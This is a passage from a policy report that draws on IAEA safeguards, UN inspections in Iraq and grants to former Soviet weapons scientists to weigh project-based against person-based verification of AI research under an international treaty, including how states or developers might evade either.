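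The reply also assumes that human experts remain scarce and necessary. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. Once AI systems can do this research without experts, a covert project will need only computing power and a copy of a capable model. Tracking several hundred researchers will then reveal much less about whether such a project exists.

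## What do facility-centred nuclear safeguards show?

Inspectors have checked civilian nuclear programmes for more than half a century without routinely asking governments for a list of nuclear scientists. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks nuclear material and the places that hold it, and its inspectors meet scientists mainly because they work there. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. Its experience shows how much an agreement can achieve by having states declare sites and projects, and what it can miss when people leave them.

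### Accounting for nuclear material

A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material it uses for peaceful purposes. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, sets out the terms of these comprehensive safeguards agreements. The safeguards aim to detect, in good time, any diversion of significant quantities of material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Inspectors do not have to find out who took missing material or why.

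The state first reports all its nuclear material and describes the design of each facility. The IAEA uses the designs to mark out material balance areas, zones where operators can measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators keep accounts for each area, and the state reports any changes within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. Inspectors compare the reports with the operators' records, take their own measurements, and use seals and surveillance equipment to check that nothing has moved between visits. On routine inspections, they may go only to agreed "strategic points".

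The safeguards agreement says little about a facility's staff. The state must give each facility's business name and address, and explain who in the organisation is responsible for the nuclear material accounts. A user who keeps small amounts of material outside a facility must also supply a name and address, which could be an individual's. The agreement requires the names, nationalities and qualifications of inspectors, because a state may reject them. Inspectors may not give orders to a facility's staff and must make any requests through the operator. Safeguards affect an engineer at an enrichment plant only while she works there, and even then the agreement gives her no personal duty to the IAEA.

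The table shows a year's accounts for a hypothetical fuel plant, using the entries that INFCIRC/153 requires.

| Entry | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 500.0 |
| Deliveries, as measured by the supplier | +200.0 |
| Shipments to customers | −180.0 |
| Measured waste | −2.0 |
| Book inventory at the end | 518.0 |
| Correction, because the plant measured the deliveries at 199.6 kg | −0.4 |
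| Adjusted book inventory | 517.6 |
| Physical inventory at the end | 516.9 |
| Material unaccounted for | 0.7 |

The last figure is the difference between the amount of material expected from the records and the amount the inspectors find. If the measurements are accurate to within 1 kg overall, a gap of 0.7 kg is not evidence of theft, although it doesn't rule out a small one. A gap of 5 kg would need an explanation.

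In August 2011, inspectors measured uranium left over from experiments at an Iranian laboratory and found 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg the operator had declared (IAEA, 2011). The IAEA reviewed the figures in 2014 and concluded that the discrepancy was within the uncertainty of the measurements, according to its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015). The accounts did not show exactly what had happened to every kilogram, but they put an upper bound on how much could be missing.

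### What the Additional Protocol added

Material accounts can only cover material that inspectors know about. After the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while a comprehensive agreement was in force. Until then, the system had concentrated on what states declared, according to an IAEA account of the reforms that followed. An IAEA history of the negotiations records that by 1996 the agency's board had acknowledged that more information, wider access and environmental sampling (testing dust, soil or water for traces of nuclear activity) would help to detect undeclared work.

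The result was the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540, which states accept in addition to their existing safeguards agreements. Article 2 greatly expands what a state must declare, including some research that uses no nuclear material. This matters because engineers can bring a uranium-enrichment centrifuge to an advanced stage of development before they put any uranium in it.

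| Provision | What the state declares | Are names required? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.a.(i) | Location and general description of nuclear fuel cycle research without nuclear material, if the state funds, authorises or controls it | No |
| 2.b.(i) | The same for other research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain waste | No |
| 2.b.(ii) | Activities at places that the IAEA suspects of being linked to a nuclear site | On request, the "identity of the person or entity" responsible |
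| 2.a.(x) | Plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years | No |

Only one of these provisions mentions a person, and it does not require a staff list. Under the IAEA's voluntary *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), a state enters only the name of the organisation in the corresponding column. The guidelines' examples are a machine-tool company, a metal fabricator and a state railway.

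For research, the state enters the organisation, address, project title, project number, objectives and progress on the form. In one example, a government laboratory in the invented country of Ruritania is studying whether lasers could enrich uranium. Inspectors reading the entry would learn which building the team works in and when the study should finish, but not who is on the team. If a project stops, the state reports it one last time, and the form has no space to say where the researchers went.

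These declarations are the closest nuclear parallel to project-based coverage. They identify a project, give its location and track it from year to year, but they don't list the people working on it. An AI treaty could add that list to the same form. The final report would be a natural place to record each person's next employer, before coverage ends.

The Protocol's weaker duty for private research would transfer badly to AI. For such research, a state need only make "every reasonable effort" to supply the information. Private companies build most of the leading AI models, so a treaty that copied this wording would leave the work it most needed to cover under the weaker duty. The Guidelines count licensing as a form of state involvement, which suggests a way round the problem. If a treaty required governments to approve large training runs, even privately funded runs would fall under the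 stricter duty.

The Guidelines also exempt basic research. A state need not report research unless it would have a direct application if it succeeded and that application relates to one of the listed nuclear processes. Applied to AI, the same test would cover a project to make training cheaper but would probably exempt a study of why neural networks learn at all. However, a finding from the exempt study might soon make training cheaper, and a researcher could move from one kind of work to the other within the same job.

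The Protocol also gives inspectors wider access, usually with 24 hours' notice. During these visits they may look around, take samples, measure radiation and, at some locations, examine records. The Protocol does not list interviews among these activities. Inspectors can still talk to the staff who show them around, but the Protocol does not oblige a scientist to answer, and a government representative may accompany the inspectors.

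### How inspectors learn about individuals

In practice, interviews depend largely on the state's cooperation. After Iran promised full disclosure in October 2003, it made individuals available for the IAEA to question. The Security Council has sometimes tried to compel cooperation, demanding lists of Iraqi weapons personnel in 2002 and access to "persons" in Iran in 2010. These demands applied only to particular countries, and ordinary safeguards agreements contain nothing similar.

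Foreign governments also pass on information about individuals. By 2011, more than ten had given the IAEA material about suspected weapons work in Iran, including records of international travel by people said to have taken part. An inspectorate can receive such information without keeping its own list of people, but it must judge how far to trust the government that supplied it.

Published research is easier to obtain. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the IAEA's Open Source Information System, a database that automatically collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts. It updates twice a day and labels each item by country, facility, stage of the nuclear fuel cycle and, where possible, author or publisher. Software ranks the items by likely relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an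 hour a day confirming or discarding them.

With the author label, an analyst could follow one scientist's publications over many years and several employers, which no facility declaration allows. Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI and considers it highly feasible, because nobody would need a government's or a developer's permission to build it. She suggests labels for country, company, model and hardware, but the database would also need author labels to support person-based coverage.

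Tracking people through their publications would still miss those who publish nothing, including most of those on a covert project. A well-known researcher who suddenly stopped publishing might have joined such a project, but she might also have become a manager or joined a company that keeps its methods secret.

### Iran's weapons work and what followed it

The IAEA's investigation of Iran shows that the leader of a suspected weapons project can carry on after the project closes. According to information the IAEA gathered, Iran's work began at a physics research centre in the late 1980s. In the early 2000s it came together in the AMAD Plan, a set of projects led by the scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Iran halted the plan in late 2003, after fully documenting the work, and cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little evidence of their purpose. Fakhrizadeh later founded the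 Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Farsi initials).

The IAEA's 2015 assessment reached firmer conclusions about Iran's work than about the people who did it. It found that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards, including computer modelling of a nuclear device between 2005 and 2009, but not as a coordinated effort. The work did not get beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The IAEA had no credible indications of such activities after 2009.

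The assessment documents continuity in leadership and some lines of research, but it does not establish how many AMAD staff moved to SPND. FDD (2018), a publication by an American advocacy institute, goes further and calls SPND the latest name for a weapons programme that evolved from AMAD. It adds that Iran favoured sensitive work it could move quickly. That account is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's finding that the later activities were uncoordinated.

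Iran disputes most of this. It denies that the AMAD Plan existed and denies ever modelling a nuclear device. It has offered other explanations for much of the equipment, such as safer detonators and conventional weapons. When the IAEA showed it documents about the alleged programme in 2008, Iran called them forged in a 117-page reply, but acknowledged the names of some people, places and organisations in them. In 2015 it also confirmed much of what the IAEA had learned about its organisational structures. So the two sides agreed on many of the names but disagreed about what those people had been doing.

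Publications helped the IAEA to question Iran's account. IAEA analysts had found Iranian papers on the behaviour of neutrons, which Iran said drew on the work of a named individual with a doctorate. Iran showed the IAEA his thesis in April 2015, but the IAEA still noted matching passages and similar measurements in the Iranian publications and the suspected weapons studies. Nuclear material accounting would not have provided this evidence about a line of research.

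Another lead concerned a foreign expert who was in Iran from 1996 to 2001 and had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA had information that Iran installed a large cylinder at the Parchin military complex in 2000, and that the cylinder matched an explosives chamber described in his publications. Iran confirmed that he had been there but maintained that he was making nanodiamonds, tiny diamonds that have civilian uses.

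His case is a strong argument for person-based coverage. A list of people with past weapons work would have included him before he left home, and someone could have been required to report his move to Iran. Iran's declarations under INFCIRC/540 would not have disclosed the move, even if they had been accurate, because they cover research on the fuel cycle (the processes that produce and use nuclear material), which does not include the design of explosives. But a report of his move would only have helped inspectors decide where to look. It could not have shown whether he was working on weapons or nanodiamonds.

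Inspectors also lost evidence at the site itself. They asked to visit Parchin in February 2012 and first got inside the building in September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed that Iran had altered the building and demolished others nearby. When the IAEA's director general went in, the cylinder was not there. The people who had worked in the building might still have remembered the cylinder, so an inspector would want a right to find and question them.

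From August 2008 until at least late 2011, Iran did not engage substantively with the IAEA's questions about weapons work. Expert meetings took place in 2015, but Iran declined to discuss some explosives modelling, saying it was for conventional weapons. The assessment describes no interview with Fakhrizadeh, although the IAEA knew his name and role. A treaty requiring Iran to list him would have changed little unless it also required Iran to make him available for interview.

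Naming people can also put them in danger. A UN sanctions list (UN Security Council, 2012) names the nuclear scientist Fereidoun Abbasi-Davani, who had survived a bomb attack in November 2010 (AFP, 2011).

### Why expertise does not balance

Nuclear safeguards can work without listing scientists because a bomb needs material that is scarce and hard to make. An expert with a good design but no highly enriched uranium or plutonium cannot build one. In Iran's case, the IAEA found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond activities that Iran had already admitted, and no credible indication that Iran had diverted nuclear material for weapons. These findings about material gave some reassurance about what the AMAD scientists could have achieved, even though inspectors could not fully reconstruct the scientists' work.

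Advanced chips partly play the role in AI that nuclear material plays in nuclear safeguards, since they are also scarce and countable. Krawec suggests that developers could file hardware inventories modelled on the lists of nuclear material, but she considers this hard to achieve soon because it would need an international body with the power to demand them.

A small error in such an inventory could hide enough chips for a banned training run. If 16 H100 chips need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, then 1,600 could perform 10^24 in the same time, assuming they work together equally well. The draft treaty written for MIRI would ban new training at 10^24 operations. In a country with 160,000 such chips, a 1% error in the count would be enough to hide 1,600 of them.

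Counting chips also does not show what they are computing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas some older treaties required them only to check whether a substance was present. Inspectors would also need to understand what engineers told them in interviews. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate would struggle to recruit people who could recognise an evasive answer.

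The uranium accounts work because a kilogram that leaves one place must either turn up in another or remain as a gap, whereas people can pass on expertise without losing it. If Ana, the engineer who became a university teacher, explains a training method to ten students, eleven people know it and no gap appears. An account of experts would also need a unit of measurement, but two engineers with the same job title may differ greatly in what they could contribute to a covert project.

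A closed list of people does allow a simpler kind of balance. Suppose a roster has 400 names in January, 50 people join during the year and 60 leave. It should have 390 names in December. If inspectors can confirm only 387 of them, three people are unaccounted for. Inspectors can tell from the roster which three people these are, whereas they can't tell which kilogram of uranium is missing from a stockpile. But even a perfect match would not prove compliance, because someone could come to work every day and advise a covert project in the evenings.

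### What each model could borrow

Project-based coverage could reuse most of the procedure for nuclear declarations. A state would report a project before it began, just as it must supply a nuclear facility's design before material arrives, and would then update the entry regularly. INFCIRC/540 also requires a state to declare research it funds or controls "anywhere". A similar rule would stop a government from avoiding a roster by paying for a training run abroad, provided that inspectors could trace the money.

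None of this would uncover a covert project, as Iraq's secret programme showed. The Protocol addressed this problem by using wider access, sampling and outside information to look for undeclared places and activities. An AI treaty would need its own equivalents.

Person-based coverage could borrow the rule for moving nuclear material between countries. Under INFCIRC/153, the exporting state remains responsible until the importing state takes over, which must happen by the time the material arrives. If Farah, the remote worker living in Portugal, moved to Japan, Portugal would have to keep her on its list until Japan confirmed her arrival. The comparison is limited because a uranium shipment can be held until the paperwork is done, while Farah may fly out the day she decides to leave.

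The IAEA's database of publications is a better guide to finding people whom no state had listed than its material accounts are. If a name appeared often in relevant research but on no national list, inspectors would have a reason to ask why. A state could also use the database to show that a researcher had worked openly on permitted subjects.

Either model would still depend on access. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had not let inspectors visit it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran had also kept inspectors out of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed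 in June 2025. On 19 November, four Western governments jointly pressed Iran to let them back in, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). A state could likewise file its roster of AI personnel on time and then refuse every interview request.

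## What happened when governments followed weapons scientists?

In the winter of 2002–03, the Iraqi government had to give UN inspectors the names of people who had worked on its weapons programmes. It supplied a short list, and few of the people inspectors asked to interview would speak to them in private. A decade earlier, Western governments had begun paying former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, which gave the scientists and their institutes a reason to identify themselves. Both efforts selected people by their past work, so they are the closest precedents for person-based coverage.

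### The demand for names in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from UNSCOM, a special UN commission, destroyed large quantities of weapons over the next seven years. Iraq said it had destroyed others itself in the summer of 1991, but had little evidence of this. Inspections stopped in December 1998.

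The UN Security Council restarted weapons inspections in Iraq with Resolution 1441, which it adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. The IAEA handled nuclear questions, and UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, handled the rest. Iraq had to give both bodies the names of all personnel "currently and formerly associated" with its weapons programmes and their research, development and production facilities. The list would have had to include a chemist who had left in 1990 to teach school as well as one who still worked there. The resolution didn't limit the list by skill or seniority, so a strict reading would also have included typists and drivers. Inspectors could also interview people in private, inside Iraq or abroad.

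Blix asked for the names on 12 December. According to an IAEA press statement (2002), a list of more than 500 people arrived on 28 December. Blix's *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (2003) puts UNMOVIC's share at 393 people, with 117 in the chemical field, 120 in the biological field and 156 in missiles. Blix called this inadequate. The list omitted even some people Iraq had named in its own earlier declarations.

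On 27 January, *An Update on Inspection* (Blix, 2003) compared the roughly 400 names Iraq had first provided with more than 3,500 that UNSCOM had collected from interviews, documents and other sources. Iraq had by then added about 80 people, but its list was still only about 14% as long as UNSCOM's.

### How short was the list?

How complete Iraq's list was depends on who should have been on it. UNMOVIC's *Interlinks between Iraq’s Weapons Programmes* estimates that between 1,500 and 2,000 people worked directly in the chemical programme from 1981 to 1991, including about 60 with doctorates, 200 engineers and 600 technicians. The table compares the first 117 names Iraq gave for the programme with three possible definitions of who should have been listed, on the generous assumption that everyone Iraq named fits each definition.

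| Who counts as chemical weapons personnel | Estimated number | Largest share Iraq could have listed |
|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates and engineers | 260 | 45% |
| The same, plus technicians | 860 | 14% |
| Everyone directly involved | 1,500–2,000 | 6–8% |

Iraq's list of people in its chemical programme was too short even if it was meant to include only the important ones. Iraq had named fewer than 132 "experts, specialists, and technicians" for the entire programme, according to a joint press statement published by the IAEA (2003). UNMOVIC's databases contained more than 325 people who had done research or held responsible production posts at a single site, the Muthanna State Establishment. On 14 March 2003, four days before the inspectors left Iraq, it submitted 183 more names for the chemical programme, bringing its total to fewer than 315, still below the figure for Muthanna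 alone.

Iraq named 120 people in the biological field, more than the roughly 100 UNMOVIC estimated had been directly involved. But UNMOVIC thought that only about 25 of the 100 were key personnel, and a list of 120 could include dozens of minor figures and still omit several of those 25.

Missiles were a harder case because Iraq could lawfully build short-range ones. The same workshops and military units supported both permitted and prohibited missiles, so UNMOVIC found it difficult to say how many people had worked specifically on the prohibited types. An AI treaty would have this difficulty throughout, because the engineers who could carry out a banned training run mostly do the same work on permitted ones.

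### What the inspectors' own list was worth

Without UNSCOM's records, UNMOVIC would have had little basis for objecting to a list of 393 people. UNMOVIC identified about 1,400 chemical programme staff beyond the roughly 200 it credited Iraq with declaring. The names came from documents that Iraq had supplied or inspectors had found, including a Muthanna telephone directory, scientific and financial reports, and records of Ba'ath party meetings. Because nobody had compiled these papers for inspectors, they were useful for checking Iraq's declarations.

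Two lists can also give an estimate of how many people are missing from both. Ecologists use the method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose a state declares 400 AI researchers, inspectors have independently collected 300 names, and 240 people appear on both lists. The state has declared 240 of the 300 people the inspectors know about, or 80%. If those 300 are a fair sample of everyone who should be covered, the state's 400 are also about 80% of the total, so the total is about

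400 × 300 / 240 = 500.

About 100 people are therefore missing from the declaration. The inspectors can name 60 of them and have never heard of the other 40.

The estimate fails if the state knows which names the inspectors have. The state could then declare all 300 of those people and a few more, and its list would look complete. Inspectors should therefore keep their own list secret until they receive the declaration. The method also underestimates the total if the same people tend to be missing from both lists. This would happen with the staff of a covert project if inspectors built their list from published papers and contributor lists.

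Iraq did not even exploit the first weakness. It knew whom it had named in the past, and it could have guessed many of the people UNSCOM had interviewed because its officials had often sat in on the interviews. A minimally careful deception would have included them all. Iraq may have left names out as much through carelessness or contempt for the request as through a plan to hide particular scientists.

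Iraq was more forthcoming when the names might help its case. According to Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council* (2003), on 12 February Iraq gave UNMOVIC a list of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying chemical weapons in 1991. Similar lists for biological weapons and missiles followed. Blix welcomed them, but in his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003) he reasoned that if Iraq still had such detailed information about who had destroyed the weapons, it surely had records of how much they had destroyed.

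### Minders and tape recorders

Knowing a scientist's name did not guarantee inspectors a candid conversation. The first 11 people whom UNMOVIC asked for private interviews in Baghdad all refused. They would talk only at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate, or at least with an Iraqi official present. Blix suggested they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. During site inspections, Iraq sometimes provided as many as five official escorts, known as minders, for each inspector, until it agreed in January to reduce the ratio to about one to one.

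The number of private interviews rose as war approached. The figures below are cumulative and come from Blix's briefings, UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) and the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

| Date in 2003 | People asked | Private interviews accepted or held |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 11 | 0 |
| 28 February | 28 | 3 |
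| 7 March | 38 | 10 |
| 18 March | 54 | 14 |

Iraq had promised on 20 January to encourage people to accept interviews, so a government that wanted its scientists to talk could evidently influence some of them. This influence also makes the interviews harder to trust. Blix thought the first three were informative, but he doubted that anyone inside Iraq could be free of pressure and planned to request interviews abroad. The IAEA had worked out how to hold them, including guarantees of asylum for those who wanted it, but the inspectors left before any took place. They also left before they could question people who had helped to destroy Iraq's anthrax, which was one of the most important unresolved issues.

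Iraq had coached witnesses before. It told UNSCOM that it had destroyed certain missile launchers in July 1991, and for six years it prepared the people UNSCOM interviewed to support that story. Iraq changed the date to October after aerial photographs showed no destruction at the sites in July. Baker and colleagues, in their work on AI verification, expect separate interviews to expose an agreed false story, but in this case years of interviews failed to do so before the photographs did.

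### A better list for the nuclear programme

The IAEA had more success in Iraq during the same months. It persuaded Iraq to expand its list of nuclear personnel to more than 300 people and to add where each now worked, according to an IAEA statement. The final version named 430 key technical staff, including the great majority of the essential ones, according to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). The IAEA interviewed 17 people it had selected, at places it chose. At first they insisted on an Iraqi observer, but later they agreed to meet the inspectors alone if they could tape the conversation. Only two eventually spoke in private without a tape, but the IAEA found most of the interviews a significant help.

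Adding workplaces to its list of names helped the IAEA check whether a group of experts had stayed together. From 1987 to 1991, one group had done all of Iraq's research on centrifuges for enriching uranium. Using the list and interviews with the group's former members, the IAEA found that less than a third of the staff remained at the successor company, and that the core of expertise appeared to have largely broken up. In Iran, by contrast, the IAEA did not establish in its final assessment how many of the suspected weapons staff had moved to a successor organisation.

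This is the strongest evidence in either case for following people after a project ends. It also means a list can help a state that is telling the truth. Blix made the same argument to the Security Council on 9 January, responding to Iraqi comments that likened the inspectors' efforts to spying. He said that if former weapons staff had demonstrably moved to permitted work, that would give some support to Iraq's claim that the programmes had ended.

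The nuclear list may have been so much better because Iraq had less to lose by naming nuclear staff and knew that the IAEA could recognise a bad list. The IAEA had reported a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1997 and had no unresolved disarmament issues by the end of 1998. The chemical and biological files still had many unanswered questions, and each new witness could have raised more. This explanation fits the record, but no source confirms that Iraqi officials reasoned this way.

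### Missing names and missing weapons

Many governments took Iraq's poor answers as a sign that it still had forbidden weapons. Its list of chemical personnel was badly incomplete, yet chemical weapons production had ended in 1991, according to UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*. After the invasion, Blix told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of continued or resumed weapons of mass destruction programmes. Long lists of items remained unaccounted for, but he said it was "not justified to jump to the conclusion" that they existed (UN News, *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council*, 2003). But Iraq was not fully compliant, since it had worked on prohibited missiles while inspectors were away between 1999 and 2002.

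The people missing from the list therefore revealed little about what Iraq was doing in 2003, because most of them belonged to programmes that had ended 12 years earlier. UNMOVIC traces the distrust to the early 1990s, when Iraq gave inspectors so much false information that it later found it almost impossible to convince them of anything. An AI inspectorate that discovers 50 researchers missing from a list should find and question them, but it should not treat their omission as proof of a covert training run.

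Iraq was also an extreme case. It had lost a war, was under sanctions and faced invasion, and inspectors could go almost anywhere without notice. UNMOVIC warns that many of its lessons may not apply to other inspection regimes. The parties to an AI treaty would probably have more power to refuse, so an AI inspectorate dealing with an uncooperative major power may not match the interview figures above. But a state that had joined voluntarily might have less to hide.

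### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its weapons scientists lost much of their income, and Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to hostile states or terrorists. The United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which funded civilian projects for former weapons scientists. The US Department of Energy started its own programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, in 1994. It aimed to give the scientists non-military work at first and private-sector jobs in the long run, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress.

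Grants were given because of scientists' past weapons work, but the money went to projects. A team proposed civilian research and listed its members, who stated their weapons experience. The funders had no complete register of Soviet weapons scientists to check these statements against, so they relied heavily on the scientists and their institutes. A project could also employ people with no weapons background, such as technicians and younger researchers.

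GAO examined 97 of the department's projects and found that more than half of the roughly 6,450 scientists involved claimed no weapons-related experience. Officials at ten Russian and Ukrainian institutes told GAO that the programme helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which was not its purpose. The department had reported engaging more than 16,770 scientists in total, without separating those who had worked on weapons from those who had not.

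The scientists in GAO's count claimed no weapons experience and the programme paid them anyway, so they had not lied to get the money. An institute had a strong incentive to spread a grant among its staff, and the department had little reason to object because funding more scientists made the programme look successful. The department accepted many of GAO's recommendations for tighter management but resisted a fundamental reassessment of the programme.

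There is a reasonable case for paying some people without weapons experience, since a weapons designer can't run a civilian laboratory alone and his project may need several assistants. But this argument suits a grant programme better than a register. If inspectors had used the department's payment records as a list of people to watch, more than half of the names would have been of little use to them.

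### Did the grants keep scientists at home?

Bellona (2008), a Norwegian environmental group, judged that the programme had apparently prevented a "brain drain", because relatively little nuclear know-how had spread from Russia to countries hostile to the United States. The spread could also have been small because few scientists wanted to leave, or because the Russian security services stopped them. Bellona also reported that GAO and many Russian scientists and experts it had interviewed said the American money had become redundant.

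Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber offered more direct evidence in a 2005 article in *International Security*, for which they surveyed 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. Scientists may act differently when they receive an actual offer, and those who won grants may already have had better prospects at home. Still, the survey suggests that money can reduce the temptation to leave, which a list of names would not do on its own.

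The grants could not control what the rest of an institute's staff did, so one scientist could do grant-funded civilian research while a colleague worked on something the donors opposed. Some of the participating institutes also supplied technology and expertise for the nuclear power plant that Russia was building at Bushehr in Iran. Arnaudo reports in *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program* that this led some American lawmakers to ask whether the grant programme was indirectly helping Iran's nuclear programme.

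### What an AI list would reward

Iraq omitted people who belonged on its list, while the grant programme paid many people outside its intended group. Incentives explain much of the difference. A Russian institute could gain another salary by adding a name, but Iraq would only create another potential witness, with no obvious reward.

A simple inequality describes the choice. Let *c* be the cost of being listed, *b* the benefit, *q* the chance that inspectors discover an omission and *F* the penalty for it. Someone who cares only about these four things will stay off the list if

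*c* − *b* > *q* × *F*.

Suppose an engineer would pay $5,000 a year to avoid interviews and job reports, and registering brings her no benefit. If inspectors have a 10% chance of discovering her, the penalty has to reach $50,000 before she registers. If an independent list raises that chance to 50%, a $10,000 penalty is enough. Iraq illustrates why the penalty matters as well as the chance of discovery. Inspectors had already discovered thousands of omissions, but an incomplete list carried no fixed penalty of its own, and Iraq added names slowly as general pressure on it grew.

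A list of AI personnel would probably start out incomplete, as Iraq's did. Article IX of the draft AI agreement, for instance, allows interviews and employment monitoring but offers researchers nothing in return for being identified. States would also want to hide their best people from foreign recruiters, and those are the people inspectors would most need to know about.

Paying people to register would work less well than it did with Soviet scientists, whose salaries had collapsed so far that a modest grant mattered to them. A stipend of $20,000 would draw recent graduates who had once fine-tuned a small model onto the list, but not highly paid engineers at frontier AI companies. A larger payment might make sense for researchers whose work the treaty had banned, provided that they had to document their past work. They could often do so more easily than Soviet scientists, because much AI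 work leaves public papers and code.

Permission to work would be a better reward for those still in the field. If a treaty allowed only registered people to use the largest permitted computing clusters, registration would be most valuable to the engineers who need those clusters. But employers would then have a reason to register everyone who might ever need access, so the register would again include some people it shouldn't. Engineers recruited for a covert project would also have no use for the permission that registration gives.

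## Which model is harder to evade?

Person-based coverage would be harder for a secret state project to evade, because most of the project's staff would not be on any declared roster. Project-based coverage would work better against a known company that breaks the rules. Neither would be very effective against a small group with a few chips. Scher's study of restrictions on AI research considers these three kinds of violator: a state with strong security and perhaps secret data centres, an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek that generally obeys the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources.

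The table sets out five gaps that could let a violator's staff escape notice.

| Gap | Project-based coverage | Person-based coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared work | No roster exists | Experts still owe job reports |
| Work kept below the trigger | No roster exists | Experts owe reports whatever the size of their experiments |
| People never listed | Mostly staff of undeclared projects | Experts whom the state omits or whose past work was secret |
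| Newly trained people | Listed from their first day, if the state declares the project | Missing until they meet the criterion |
| False job reports | Little scope, because access records show who works on a project | Possible for as long as the duty to report lasts |

### A covert state project

A covert project does not file a roster, so under project-based coverage inspectors could only trace people who had left declared projects, and their records of each person would end at the last roster entry. They would have no records of staff who came from universities or defence laboratories.

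Under person-based coverage, an expert who joined the covert project would still have to report her job. She would need to file a false report or keep a real job as cover, and other people would have to support the story for as long as the project lasted. Suppose 24 experts file false reports and inspectors check a random 10% of all reports each year. If checking a false report always exposed it, inspectors would have a 92% chance of finding at least one in the first year. If employers backed up the false reports so that nine out of ten passed a check, the chance would drop to 21%.

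The state also helps to compile the list, so it could leave people off, as Iraq did with its weapons scientists. Even a list compiled honestly can miss a newly trained engineer whose first relevant job is secret. Training newcomers would probably take time, though. Scher describes the skills needed to advance frontier AI as rare, and estimates that the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

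Harack and colleagues expect states to make extraordinary efforts at evasion only when the stakes are high. When the stakes are low, interviews across an organisation could make inspectors fairly certain that it is complying.

### A known developer that breaks the rules

Inspectors know where an established developer is and who most of its staff are. Project-based coverage gives them the right to question the people who work most closely with its computers, including technicians who might notice an undeclared job on the same cluster.

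Job reports are less useful here because they record a person's employer, not her task. If Carla, the engineer who supports three models at one company, moved from permitted work to a banned project at the same company, her job report would still be true. Under project-based coverage, she would leave one roster without joining another, which would give inspectors a reason to ask what she was working on.

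Scher suggests further measures that suit companies. At least five employees from different divisions could periodically sign statements that no restricted research is under way or planned. This would be cheap, but he expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Financial rewards are more promising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects from their reports, and it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Fines on AI companies could fund a similar scheme. A state running a covert project is unlikely to pay a fine, so someone else would have to fund rewards for exposing it.

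Project-based coverage is weakest against a developer whose banned research never needs a large training run. No rule requires a roster for such research, so the developer can evade coverage without falsifying one.

### A small independent group

A small group's work would probably stay below any trigger, so project-based coverage would miss it. Person-based coverage would include members who met the criterion, and inspectors could interview them, but it might miss a self-taught programmer. Scher expects that if such groups make progress at all, they will do so slowly and with help from many people, or by finding a new approach to AI.

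The slow route is easier to detect because its many contributors have to communicate with one another, and Scher thinks some might publish their results for ideological reasons. Inspectors who followed public papers and code could find those people without either list. A few people quietly pursuing a new approach would leave much less evidence, and no source describes a reliable way to find them.

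### How much computing power does a new idea need?

The size of this gap depends on how much research fits below the trigger. Barnett (2025) tried to measure this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the earlier models they were based on. All concern pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. They include the transformer, which is the basic design of modern language models, and FlashAttention, which speeds up one of the transformer's central calculations.

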